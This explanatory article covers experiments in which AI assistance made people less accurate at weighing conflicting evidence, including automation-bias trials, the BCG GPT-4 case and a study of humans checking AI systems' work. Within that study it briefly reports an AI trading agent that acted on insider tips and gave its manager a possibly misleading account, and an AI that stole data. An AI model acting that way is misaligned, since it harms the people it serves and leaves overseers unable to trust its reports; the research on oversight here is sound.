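# When AI assistance makes people worse at judging conflicting evidence

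## Judging conflicting evidence with an AI assistant

Some judgements have a correct answer that no single document contains. A doctor compares a scan with a patient's history, or an auditor compares a firm's accounts with its invoices, and has to decide which to trust when they conflict. People now often do such work with an AI assistant, a program that offers a summary, a recommendation or a finished answer. The assistance helps on average, but in several experiments people with an assistant reached the correct conclusion less often than people working alone.

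An invented example shows how that can happen. A buyer at a small factory has to pick the supplier with the lowest cost per usable part. A price table lists supplier A at £9.20 a part and supplier B at £9.60. Deeper in the file, an inspector notes that A's figures leave out returns, and that about one A part in ten goes back without a refund. Each usable part from A therefore costs about £10.20. B has hardly any returns, so it is the right choice.

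This is an *evaluative task*, meaning one with a correct answer that a person reaches by weighing conflicting information. The table supports A and the note supports B, so giving them equal weight produces a tie. To choose correctly, the buyer has to see that the note undermines the table.

If the buyer uses an assistant that sees only the table, it recommends A, for reasons that are sound given the table alone. A careful buyer would have read the whole file and found the note without the assistant, but may now stop reading before reaching it. A hasty buyer would never have opened the note and would have picked A anyway. The same bad recommendation can therefore lead the careful buyer to a wrong decision without changing the hasty buyer's, so the AI's error rate alone doesn't show how much harm it does.

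Working that out requires three figures. *Unaided accuracy* is how often people are right without the AI. *Assisted accuracy* is how often they are right when they can see or consult it. *AI-alone accuracy* is how often the AI is right on its own.

### Worse than what?

"AI made people worse" can mean that assisted accuracy fell below unaided accuracy. It can also mean that people with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, or worse than whichever of the two was better. These claims come apart easily. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The assistant improved people's accuracy by 14 points, and yet anyone who had simply copied its answers would have done 4 points better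 still. The same researchers ran a bird-identification task with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. There people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. That last result is *complementarity*: a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. (Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy.)

The hotel pattern is the usual one. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI, but newer results are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and code 420 papers on only generative AI, and found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. The shortfall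 estimate is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments test the AI by itself.

So an assistant that makes people less accurate is an exception to the average. But results varied enormously between experiments in both reviews, and the pooled figures mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. Someone choosing a tool for one kind of judgement therefore can't tell from a pooled gain whether that judgement is among the exceptions.

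From here on, "worse" means worse than people working alone, unless stated otherwise. An organisation needs this comparison when deciding whether to give an assistant to people who already do the job. It is also the natural comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the machine. The other two comparisons matter when the AI could do the job by itself.

Accuracy here means whether the judgement is correct, which is separate from how quickly it is made. In the 2023 consulting experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, consultants with AI finished a business problem sooner but were right less often. They were right 71% or 60% of the time, depending on the version of the help, compared with 84% without AI.

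Loss of skill over months of use is also a separate problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a failure of judgement on one occasion from a lasting habit of letting the system do the thinking, and notes that each can occur without the other. The habit may weaken people's own skills. Computer Weekly, reporting on the International AI Safety Report, mentions a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. A drop like that is a concern for monitoring because it lowers the unaided accuracy against which people later judge the assistant.

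### Four ways of going wrong

*Over-reliance* is following wrong AI advice when the person could have done better without it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this behavior from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a doctor short of time can follow a system without trusting it much.

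Researchers disagree about the second half of that definition. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten excluded people whose answers were already wrong before they saw the advice, and the remaining two used a third scheme. Both buyers in the invented example over-rely on the assistant by the first method, but only the careful one does by the second. The second method is more useful for finding out what the assistant changed, though it requires knowing, or estimating, what people would have done without the advice.

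*Under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. Suppose the assistant has both the table and the inspector's note and recommends B, but the buyer remembers a bad recommendation from last month and orders from A. The causes Ibrahim and colleagues list include distrust after past errors and people's overestimates of their own ability. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) says that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance, although researchers have studied it less. Any remedy for over-reliance that makes people suspicious of everything the assistant produces clearly risks causing under-reliance.

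*Anchoring* is staying too close to the first answer seen, even when later evidence should change it. Suppose the careful buyer does read the inspector's note after seeing the recommendation for A. The buyer marks A down a little, decides that the returns are probably manageable, and still signs with A. Telling this buyer to read the whole file would not help, because the buyer has already read it and given the note too little weight.

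*Automation bias* is the older term for errors that come from trusting an automated aid over other available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses it more loosely for the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The standard example is a flight simulator trial described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert by itself was not enough to diagnose a fire.

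People may not be able to correct such errors from memory either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, and the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.

### Early experiments with imperfect aids

The term came out of cockpit research in the 1990s, when airlines were giving flight computers more and more tasks in the hope of reducing human error. The method of those experiments still applies to AI assistants. Researchers give one group an aid that is good but imperfect, give another group none, and look closely at what happens when the aid fails. The software in the original experiments had little in common with a present-day language model, and its error rates can't be used to estimate today's.

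Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. They also pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, the computer announced these events and told them what to press.

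The aid was right on 88 of 100 events. It gave no prompt for six events, and for the other six it gave a prompt that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had warned the aided students that the aid could fail and told them that the other instruments were always accurate.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka calls these omission errors. Commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, were more common. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), even though a reliable instrument on the same screen contradicted them.

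Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the students without the aid outperformed those with it. That holds for the events that the aid failed to announce, but the aided students did better over the whole session, at least on the totals in the NASA report. They gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided students. Their advantage on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly (83.03 correct against 71.85) outweighed their losses on the other twelve. The aid alone was 88% accurate, slightly below the aided students. So in this classic demonstration of automation bias, the aid improved overall accuracy compared with people working alone.

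The damage shows up only in *accuracy when the AI is wrong*, which is how often people are right on the items the AI gets wrong. *Accuracy when the AI is right* is the same measure for the items the AI gets right. An aid can raise accuracy when the AI is right and sharply lower it when the AI is wrong, so the overall result depends on the proportion of each kind of item. In this experiment, the researchers set that proportion.

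Blind trust in the aid does not explain the errors well, because the aided students underestimated how many events it announced, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference between two-person crews and students flying alone on either kind of error.

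These students, though, only had to look at an instrument they knew to be accurate, so they didn't have to weigh any evidence. Reading a mammogram, a breast X-ray, is closer to an evaluative task, because many signs are ambiguous and the reader has to decide whether together they justify calling the patient back.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied readers who used computer-aided detection, software that marks possible cancers on the image and leaves the interpretation to the reader. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately chose cancers that the software handled badly. It had marked the right place in only ten of them. Twenty readers who saw the films with the software's marks recalled 52% of the cancers. This surprised the researchers, so they asked 19 other readers to judge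 the same films without the marks, and those readers recalled 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

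The gap is widest where the software had marked nothing. Alberdi and colleagues report that, overall, 73% of decisions were correct with the software and 81% without it, although their breakdown by type of case gives about 78% for the figure without it. Either way, readers did worse with the software than without it, whereas the student pilots had not done worse with assistance.

Several things weaken the comparison. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, though leaving them out still gives 61% against 73%. Most importantly, the software missed far more cancers in this set than it normally would, and the readers, who had found it sensitive in an earlier trial, were not warned. In that earlier trial, with 50 readers and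 a more ordinary mix of 180 cases, the marks did not significantly change average performance. The 2004 result is good evidence of what happens to readers when the software fails, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often patients were harmed.

Alberdi and colleagues had two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly and never seen the abnormality. Or they may have seen it, noticed that the software had not marked it, and convinced themselves it was harmless. The researchers thought both might have happened, but they could not separate the two with their data.

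## The consulting experiment in which AI users did worse

Unlike the mammography comparison, an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, used random assignment. In spring 2023, BCG consultants were randomly assigned to work on a business case with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Those with GPT-4 chose the wrong answer more than twice as often. But BCG had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, which limits what anyone can conclude from the result.

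Academics from several business schools advised BCG on the design and analysed the data. They published the results under the title *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first as a working paper in September 2023 and then in the journal *Organization Science* in 2026. The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants without management duties. Of the 758, 373 worked on the case, and the other 385 did product-development tasks that suited GPT-4.

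The participants had good reason to try hard. BCG told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

### A case that GPT-4 would get wrong

The consultants had to advise the chief executive of Kleding, an invented company, on which of its three brands (Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids) to invest in to increase revenue. Each consultant had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, justified the choice and suggested ways to improve the brand.

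They had a spreadsheet of financial results for each brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. The interviews included details that changed how a reader should interpret the figures, though the spreadsheet seemed complete on its own. Someone who took both into account would choose a different brand from the one GPT-4 recommended. The interviews play the same role as the inspector's note in the supplier example.

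The buyer's assistant in that example saw only the price table, but GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even though it had the interviews. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that it processed the numbers correctly but missed a critical insight in the interviews. So BCG couldn't have prevented the error just by giving GPT-4 the whole file.

The designers started from the kind of case that BCG uses in job interviews, then revised and tested it several times. Ethan Mollick, one of the academics, wrote on his blog One Useful Thing in September 2023 that a suitable case was hard to find because GPT-4 could do so much of what the consultants could. In BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) write that the team made the case complex enough for GPT-4's first answer to be wrong,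 but that a consultant could still get the right answer by prompting the model to think the problem through.

To measure each consultant's ability, the researchers first had them all solve a similar case without AI, about which of Kleding's sales channels to focus on. One group then did the brand case without AI, a second could use GPT-4, and a third could use GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it. Using the model was optional, but nearly everyone with access used it at least once.

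### Fewer right answers, better-written notes

BCG consultants marked each note right or wrong according to the brand it recommended.

| Group | Consultants | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

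Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right about 65% of the time. That is 19 percentage points below the group without AI, or about 23% lower in relative terms. The researchers wrote "19 percentage points" in the abstract of the 2023 working paper, and Candelon and colleagues report the 23%. The phrase "19% less likely" in the abstract of the journal version is a mistake, because a relative drop of 19% would have left the AI users at about 68%.

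Of the 129 consultants working alone, 20 chose the wrong brand, compared with 85 of the 244 who had GPT-4. Chance in how consultants were assigned to groups is unlikely to explain the difference. If GPT-4 had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows of the table would occur in about two of every thousand such experiments.

Although the consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those working alone, about two-thirds of them still got the case right. Anyone who pasted in the model's first answer would have got it wrong, so those who succeeded must have ignored that answer, corrected it or prompted GPT-4 until it produced a better one.

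The AI users also finished sooner, by 18% with GPT-4 alone and by 30% with the overview as well. The data don't show whether haste caused their errors. GPT-4 can draft a 600-word note in seconds, so they probably saved some of that time by typing less rather than reading less. The deadline doesn't explain the errors, since all three groups finished with at least 20 minutes of the hour left on average. BCG also doesn't consider how long work took in its performance reviews, as long as it arrived on time.

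The ratings in the last column of the table may matter most to anyone who reviews such notes. Business school students and BCG consultants rated how clear, persuasive and well structured each note was, without knowing which brand was correct. They gave higher ratings to notes written with GPT-4, even when those notes recommended the wrong brand. Wrong notes written without AI averaged 5.3. Those written with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the people in each group. That puts them at roughly 7, above the 5.95 average for correct notes written without AI.

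The comparison among wrong notes is rough, because it rests on only 20 unaided consultants. But the overall rise in ratings is clear, and it's a problem for managers who judge recommendations by the quality of the argument. Without AI, right answers came with slightly better notes than wrong ones (5.95 against 5.3), so good writing was a weak sign of good analysis. If only some staff use GPT-4, a manager may learn more from a well-argued note about who had the tool than about who had read the interviews.

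### The prompting overview did not protect people

The third group's overview lasted about half an hour. Candelon and colleagues describe it as a crash course in which consultants heard about good practice, saw an example and then tried GPT-4 on the case they had just finished. The trainers also showed them an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of problem.

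The consultants who took this course did worst. They were right 60% of the time, about 11 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 without the overview. The evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is fairly weak, although Candelon and colleagues call the overview group's performance "considerably worse". The difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the group sizes and percentages runs from the overview group doing about 1 point better to about 22 points worse. So the overview may have had no effect or done serious damage, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

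Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. That's plausible, but the results in the table don't test it. Alternatively, the overview may have led people in the brand case to copy more of GPT-4's output into their answers, as the researchers found it did in the product-development tasks. That would explain both the extra speed and any extra errors. The difference in speed between the two AI groups is much more certain than the difference in accuracy.

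The overview also combined prompting tips, practice and a warning, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The warning might have made people more careful while the practice made them more willing to use GPT-4, cancelling out or outweighing the warning's effect. The result shows that a general warning, given within an hour or so of the task and together with encouragement to use the tool, was not enough to restore the accuracy people would have had without GPT-4, but it doesn't prove that warnings are useless.

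### The jagged frontier

Among the other 385 consultants, those with AI did better. This group developed a new shoe for an invented footwear company through 18 smaller tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Graders scored their answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.38, those with GPT-4 5.68, and those with GPT-4 and the overview 5.86. The AI users also completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. The researchers put the gain in quality at about 32% in the journal version, down from around 40% in the 2023 working paper, which used two graders per answer instead of three.

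The researchers explain the contrast with the idea of a *jagged technological frontier*. They argue that the boundary of what AI models can do is irregular, so a model may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. Mollick compares the boundary to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds inwards in others. His example is that GPT-4 could write a good sonnet but couldn't reliably write a poem of exactly 50 words, because it processes text in fragments called tokens rather than in whole words.

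The main difficulty for users is that nothing indicates which tasks the model does well. Both sets of tasks looked like ordinary consulting work, but they called for opposite behaviour. In the shoe exercise, Candelon and colleagues found that people did worse the more they changed GPT-4's draft, with each 10% of divergence associated with a drop of around 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. In the brand case, anyone who left GPT-4's first answer unchanged was certain to give a wrong recommendation. No consultant did both exercises with AI, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people carry a habit from one to the other, but it's easy to imagine someone doing so in an ordinary working week.

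The contrast between the two exercises is not clean, however, because the researchers measured different things. The shoe tasks had no correct answers, so graders could only judge quality. The brand case had a correct answer, and AI users were less accurate, but graders rated their notes higher, just as they did for the shoe tasks. GPT-4 therefore helped in both exercises on the measure they roughly share. Nobody knows how the AI users would have answered a hidden factual question in the shoe exercise, such as whether the target market was large enough to be worth entering.

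The idea of the frontier also combines a claim about which tasks an AI model can do with a claim about whether people do better with its help. The researchers move between the two when they write that assistance improves performance inside the frontier and worsens it outside. But an AI can fail at a task without hurting the person who uses it, as with the hasty buyer, and an expert who knows the model's weak spot will ignore its answer. The brand case is the only task outside the frontier that they tested, so their claim about tasks outside the frontier rests on one example. The frontier is a useful way to think about the result, but the experiment didn't test the idea, which wasn't in the plan the researchers registered beforehand.

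### What one case can show

The experiment used a large sample of 373 consultants but only one case. The statistical tests show that the AI groups are very unlikely to have contained weaker people by chance, but they cannot show whether a different case would have produced the same drop, a smaller one or a gain.

The designers also deliberately looked for a case that GPT-4 would get wrong and that consultants would usually get right, and both requirements make a large drop in accuracy more likely. When 84.5% of people can solve a problem unaided, bad advice can lower accuracy by up to 84.5 points. If only 30% could solve it, accuracy could fall by at most 30 points.

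The experiment measures accuracy only when the AI is wrong. Skitka and colleagues would have missed the overall gain in their study if they had tested their student pilots only on the events that the computer got wrong. BCG might or might not have found an overall gain too if its consultants had worked through a hundred ordinary cases with GPT-4. The experiment shows that a capable assistant can make skilled people less accurate on a task from their own profession, but not how often this happens.

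The designers had trouble finding a suitable case, which hints that such cases were uncommon, even in 2023. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because they needed a problem that most consultants could solve within an hour. Real projects might have many contradictory documents and no clean answer, and GPT-4 could have failed on those more often.

The participants were volunteers near the start of their careers, with up to four years of work experience on average, and the researchers note that experienced managers might respond differently. Across all three groups, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to choose the right brand, after adjusting for other characteristics. Experience therefore seems to help with the case, but this result doesn't show whether it also protects people from a wrong answer by the AI. Talent alone apparently didn't, since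 even the consultants who had done best on the first case performed 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it, according to Candelon and colleagues.

The consultants also worked alone, whereas a real recommendation would usually pass through a team and a manager before reaching a client. Their review might catch some errors, but the coherence ratings suggest that this would depend on whether they read the interviews or only the note.

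### Would newer models make the same mistake?

The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then. The obvious next step would be to repeat the brand case with a current model, both working alone and used by consultants. In BCG's follow-up experiment, 480 consultants instead used AI for data-science tasks beyond their existing skills (BCG, 2024).

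*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence. It tested models without human users on 615 questions from 238 business school cases. A second AI model graded each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model that the consultants used, covered 63.9% of the checklist points on average. GPT-5.4, released about two years later, covered 87.2%.

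That is a large improvement, so a current model would probably avoid many of GPT-4's mistakes. But on the stricter score, which requires covering *every* point on the checklist, GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 47.6% of the questions, up from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model from Anthropic that the researchers added later, scored 50.9%. Many of the missing points were probably minor, and an answer can leave one out and still reach the right recommendation. But GPT-4 failed on the brand case by missing a single insight, and a partial-credit score can be high despite such an omission.

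The choice of model also matters. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a benchmark of business tasks to measure whether models find requirements hidden across several files and reach the right conclusions. Claude Fable 5 ranks first, at more than $31 per task, while the cheapest models cost a few cents and perform worse than the leaders. An organisation that gives its staff a cheap model can't assume that it will match the best results on such tests.

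A drop like the one at BCG can happen only on tasks that the AI gets wrong and the person would have got right. People disagree about whether such tasks will persist. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's prediction that AI will improve so fast that it overtakes human ability even in its weakest areas. If that happens, those tasks will largely disappear, and the sensible worry will be that people overrule correct advice.

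Mollick expects the frontier to stay jagged, partly because some failures have little to do with how well a model reasons. He cites a project in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical evidence reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years of human labour. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, which human reviewers routinely do. Those gaps caused fewer than 1% of the errors in that project, but they would matter a great deal in a case like the buyer's, where the missing document decides the answer.

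## How to measure whether assistance helps or harms

On BCG's brand case, the AI alone was almost never right. Anyone deciding whether to adopt an assistant also needs to know how often the AI is right, and what happens when it is. An organisation can find out by running an experiment with its own staff, if it has enough past cases whose correct answers it now knows.

### Running the comparison

Suppose the factory in the supplier example has 300 old purchasing files, and its accountants have since worked out which supplier was cheapest in each. The test should use all of the files or a random sample. If a manager picks the interesting ones, the set will probably contain too many hidden traps, and the results won't apply to ordinary purchasing.

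The answer key needs checking first, because its mistakes are concentrated among the AI's apparent errors. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and one in ten answers in the key is wrong, about 18 of the AI's 20 real errors will be marked as errors, but so will about 8 of its 80 right answers. Nearly a third of its apparent errors (8 out of 26) are then correct answers, and staff who accept them will be wrongly counted as over-relying on the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this. Raters seemed to have over-relied on an AI's verdict that another AI had behaved suspiciously, but when the researchers read the transcript, they found the data theft that the verdict described.

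Next, the organisation runs the AI on every file and saves its answers. These have to be the answers that staff will see, from the same model with the same documents and search access. A score from a better-equipped version of the model can be badly misleading, as it was in part of Shi and colleagues' study.

A random half of the buyers could then do the files with the assistant while the other half do the same files without it. Alternatively, every buyer could do some files with the assistant and some without, with a random draw deciding which. This needs fewer people because it compares each buyer with themselves, but no buyer should see the same file twice. If buyers will see the assistant's answer from the start in real use, they should also see it from the start in the test.

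The last step is to sort the files by whether the AI got them right, then calculate assisted and unaided accuracy for each group. This step is easy to skip, but an overall average can't replace it.

### Gains, losses and break-even accuracy

Call AI-alone accuracy *a*. On the items that the AI gets right, people with the AI usually do better than people without it, by some number of points *g* (the gain). On the items it gets wrong, they usually do worse, by *l* points (the loss). The AI is right on a share *a* of the items and wrong on the remaining 1 − *a*, so the overall effect is:

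change in accuracy = *a*·*g* − (1 − *a*)·*l*

The gains and losses cancel when *a*·*g* = (1 − *a*)·*l*. Solving for *a* gives the *break-even accuracy*:

break-even accuracy = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If the AI is more accurate than this, people do better with it overall. If it is less accurate, they do worse.

In Skitka's study of student pilots, the flight computer was right on 88 of 100 events. Students with the computer scored 12.7 points higher on those events than students without it, and 51.6 points lower on the other 12. The formula gives 0.88 × 12.7 − 0.12 × 51.6, or a gain of 5 points, which matches the difference in their total scores. Break-even accuracy was about 80%. If the computer had been right on only 75 events and the students had responded to it in the same way, they would have done about 3 points worse overall with it than without it.

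The formula for the change always holds for the items in the test because it is arithmetic. Break-even accuracy is a prediction about an AI with a different error rate, so it holds only if *g* and *l* stay the same. It exists only when *g* and *l* are both positive. If people do better when the AI is right and no worse when it is wrong, assistance helps at any level of accuracy.

Break-even accuracy also depends on the user. The careful buyer has a lot to lose from a wrong recommendation and little to gain from a right one, and the opposite is true of the hasty buyer. The same assistant could easily be accurate enough for hasty buyers but not for careful ones, so it's worth calculating the figures separately for novices and experts if there are enough of each.

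The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital that cares more about missed cancers than about false alarms should do the calculation separately for patients with and without cancer, then decide how to weigh the two results.

### A worked example with 3,957 items

Shi and colleagues tested how well people can check the work of AI systems, using tasks such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and collected 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers scored the answer that got the most votes.

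In one condition, raters had no AI. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument for it. Sonnet had ranked the candidates, but raters saw them in random order without the ranking. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Shi and colleagues call this subtask delegation.

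| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-alone accuracy (*a*) | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right, without and with help | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| Gain (*g*) | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong, without and with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Loss (*l*) | 16.1 points | 14.4 points |
| Overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
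| Change | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 69% | 56% |

Candidate answers barely changed the raters' overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The raters got about 190 more items right among the roughly 2,580 that Sonnet answered correctly, and about 220 fewer right among the roughly 1,370 that it got wrong. Their accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell by more than two-fifths, which is a serious failure for people whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes.

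Sonnet alone was also slightly more accurate than the unaided votes (65.3% against 62.5%), but showing people its answers didn't help them. To help, an AI has to exceed the break-even accuracy, not just the accuracy of the staff. In this case the break-even accuracy was higher than both figures.

The overall change of −0.8 points is too small by itself to show that candidate answers did harm overall. A rough calculation that treats the items as independent gives a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way, so the answers may have had no overall effect or a slightly positive one. By the same calculation, break-even accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The 16-point loss on Sonnet's errors is much too large to be sampling noise.

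One item illustrates such a loss. An AI trading agent bought shares after several insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted on them directly. The raters had to decide whether this message was deceptive. According to the answer key, it was not, because the agent had disclosed the part the tips played. All three unaided raters agreed with the key. The three raters with candidate answers saw an argument for each side, and all chose "deceptive", Sonnet's preferred answer. They were less confident than the unaided raters.

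Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception tasks, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

### Why the average doesn't apply to every task

Results varied widely across the eight datasets that supplied the 3,957 items. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups of people differently. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on the deception tasks and by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of factual questions that usually take several web searches to answer. The overall figure of −0.8 would therefore tell an organisation that only does fact-checking very little.

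The fall on FACTS also shows the problem with scoring a different AI from the one people used. On the part of FACTS held back for testing, Sonnet alone was right 81.2% of the time. Even if the unaided raters had been right on every question Sonnet got wrong, and the raters with candidate answers had been wrong on all of them, those questions could account for a fall of at most 18.8 points. Accuracy fell by 27.1 points, from 80.4% to 53.3%, so the raters with candidate answers must also have done worse on questions that Sonnet answered correctly.

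This is probably because the Sonnet in the accuracy test could search the web, while the Sonnet that wrote the candidate answers couldn't. Many of the lists probably misled people on questions the researchers had classified as "AI right". If so, the 7.3-point gain in the table understates how much people benefit from right answers. Nobody knows how many raters searched the web, either. If the unaided raters did and the others relied on the list, that would also have widened the gap.

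Shi and colleagues call these results observational comparisons and don't claim that the help caused the differences. They ran the three conditions as separate studies over the same few weeks, and it isn't clear from their records whether they assigned people at random. Only 11 people did the household-robot task without AI, making about 175 judgements each. If those 11 happened to be unusually careful, the assistance would look worse than it was. This is a reason for caution about one of the more worrying results, that accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without AI to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtask delegation, even as accuracy on safe plans rose.

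The measured effect of assistance also depends on whether we score individuals or three-person votes. On the held-back questions, candidate answers raised the average accuracy of individual raters from about 59% to 61% but lowered the accuracy of votes from 64.6% to 63.3%. Voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently, and people who have all read the same suggestions probably make more of the same mistakes. Break-even accuracy differs too. Using Shi and colleagues' gains and losses for individuals, which give each dataset equal weight, it is about 54% for candidate answers and 38% for subtask delegation, compared with 69% and 56% for votes. An organisation should therefore measure the accuracy of whoever makes its decisions, whether that is a single buyer or a panel.

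Two data-handling errors nearly misled the researchers, and both would be easy to repeat. Some older unaided ratings were included by mistake, so unaided votes on FACTS had about seven voters each, while assisted votes had three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so this reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers noticed. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none of the answers from subtask delegation, where the form restricted what people could type. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of delegation on that dataset.

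### Measuring how people respond to advice

The gain and the loss measure changes in accuracy, not whether people changed their minds. To measure that, researchers usually have each person answer alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed two measures for such experiments that are now in common use. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, *relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer. A score of 1 is perfect on both. A low RAIR means under-reliance on the AI, and a low RSR means over-reliance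 on it.

The two measures leave out cases in which the person's initial answer and the AI's answer are both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if someone starts and ends with the same answer as the AI, we can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) compares people's accuracy before and after they see the AI's advice, using only the cases in which the AI is wrong. Liu applied this method to public data from earlier experiments, including one in which 244 non-experts matched pictures to art periods and one in which 223 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant. Each person judged 24 images, and the AI was wrong on five.

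| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| RAIR (switching to right advice) | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| RSR (resisting wrong advice) | 66.6% | 85.1% |

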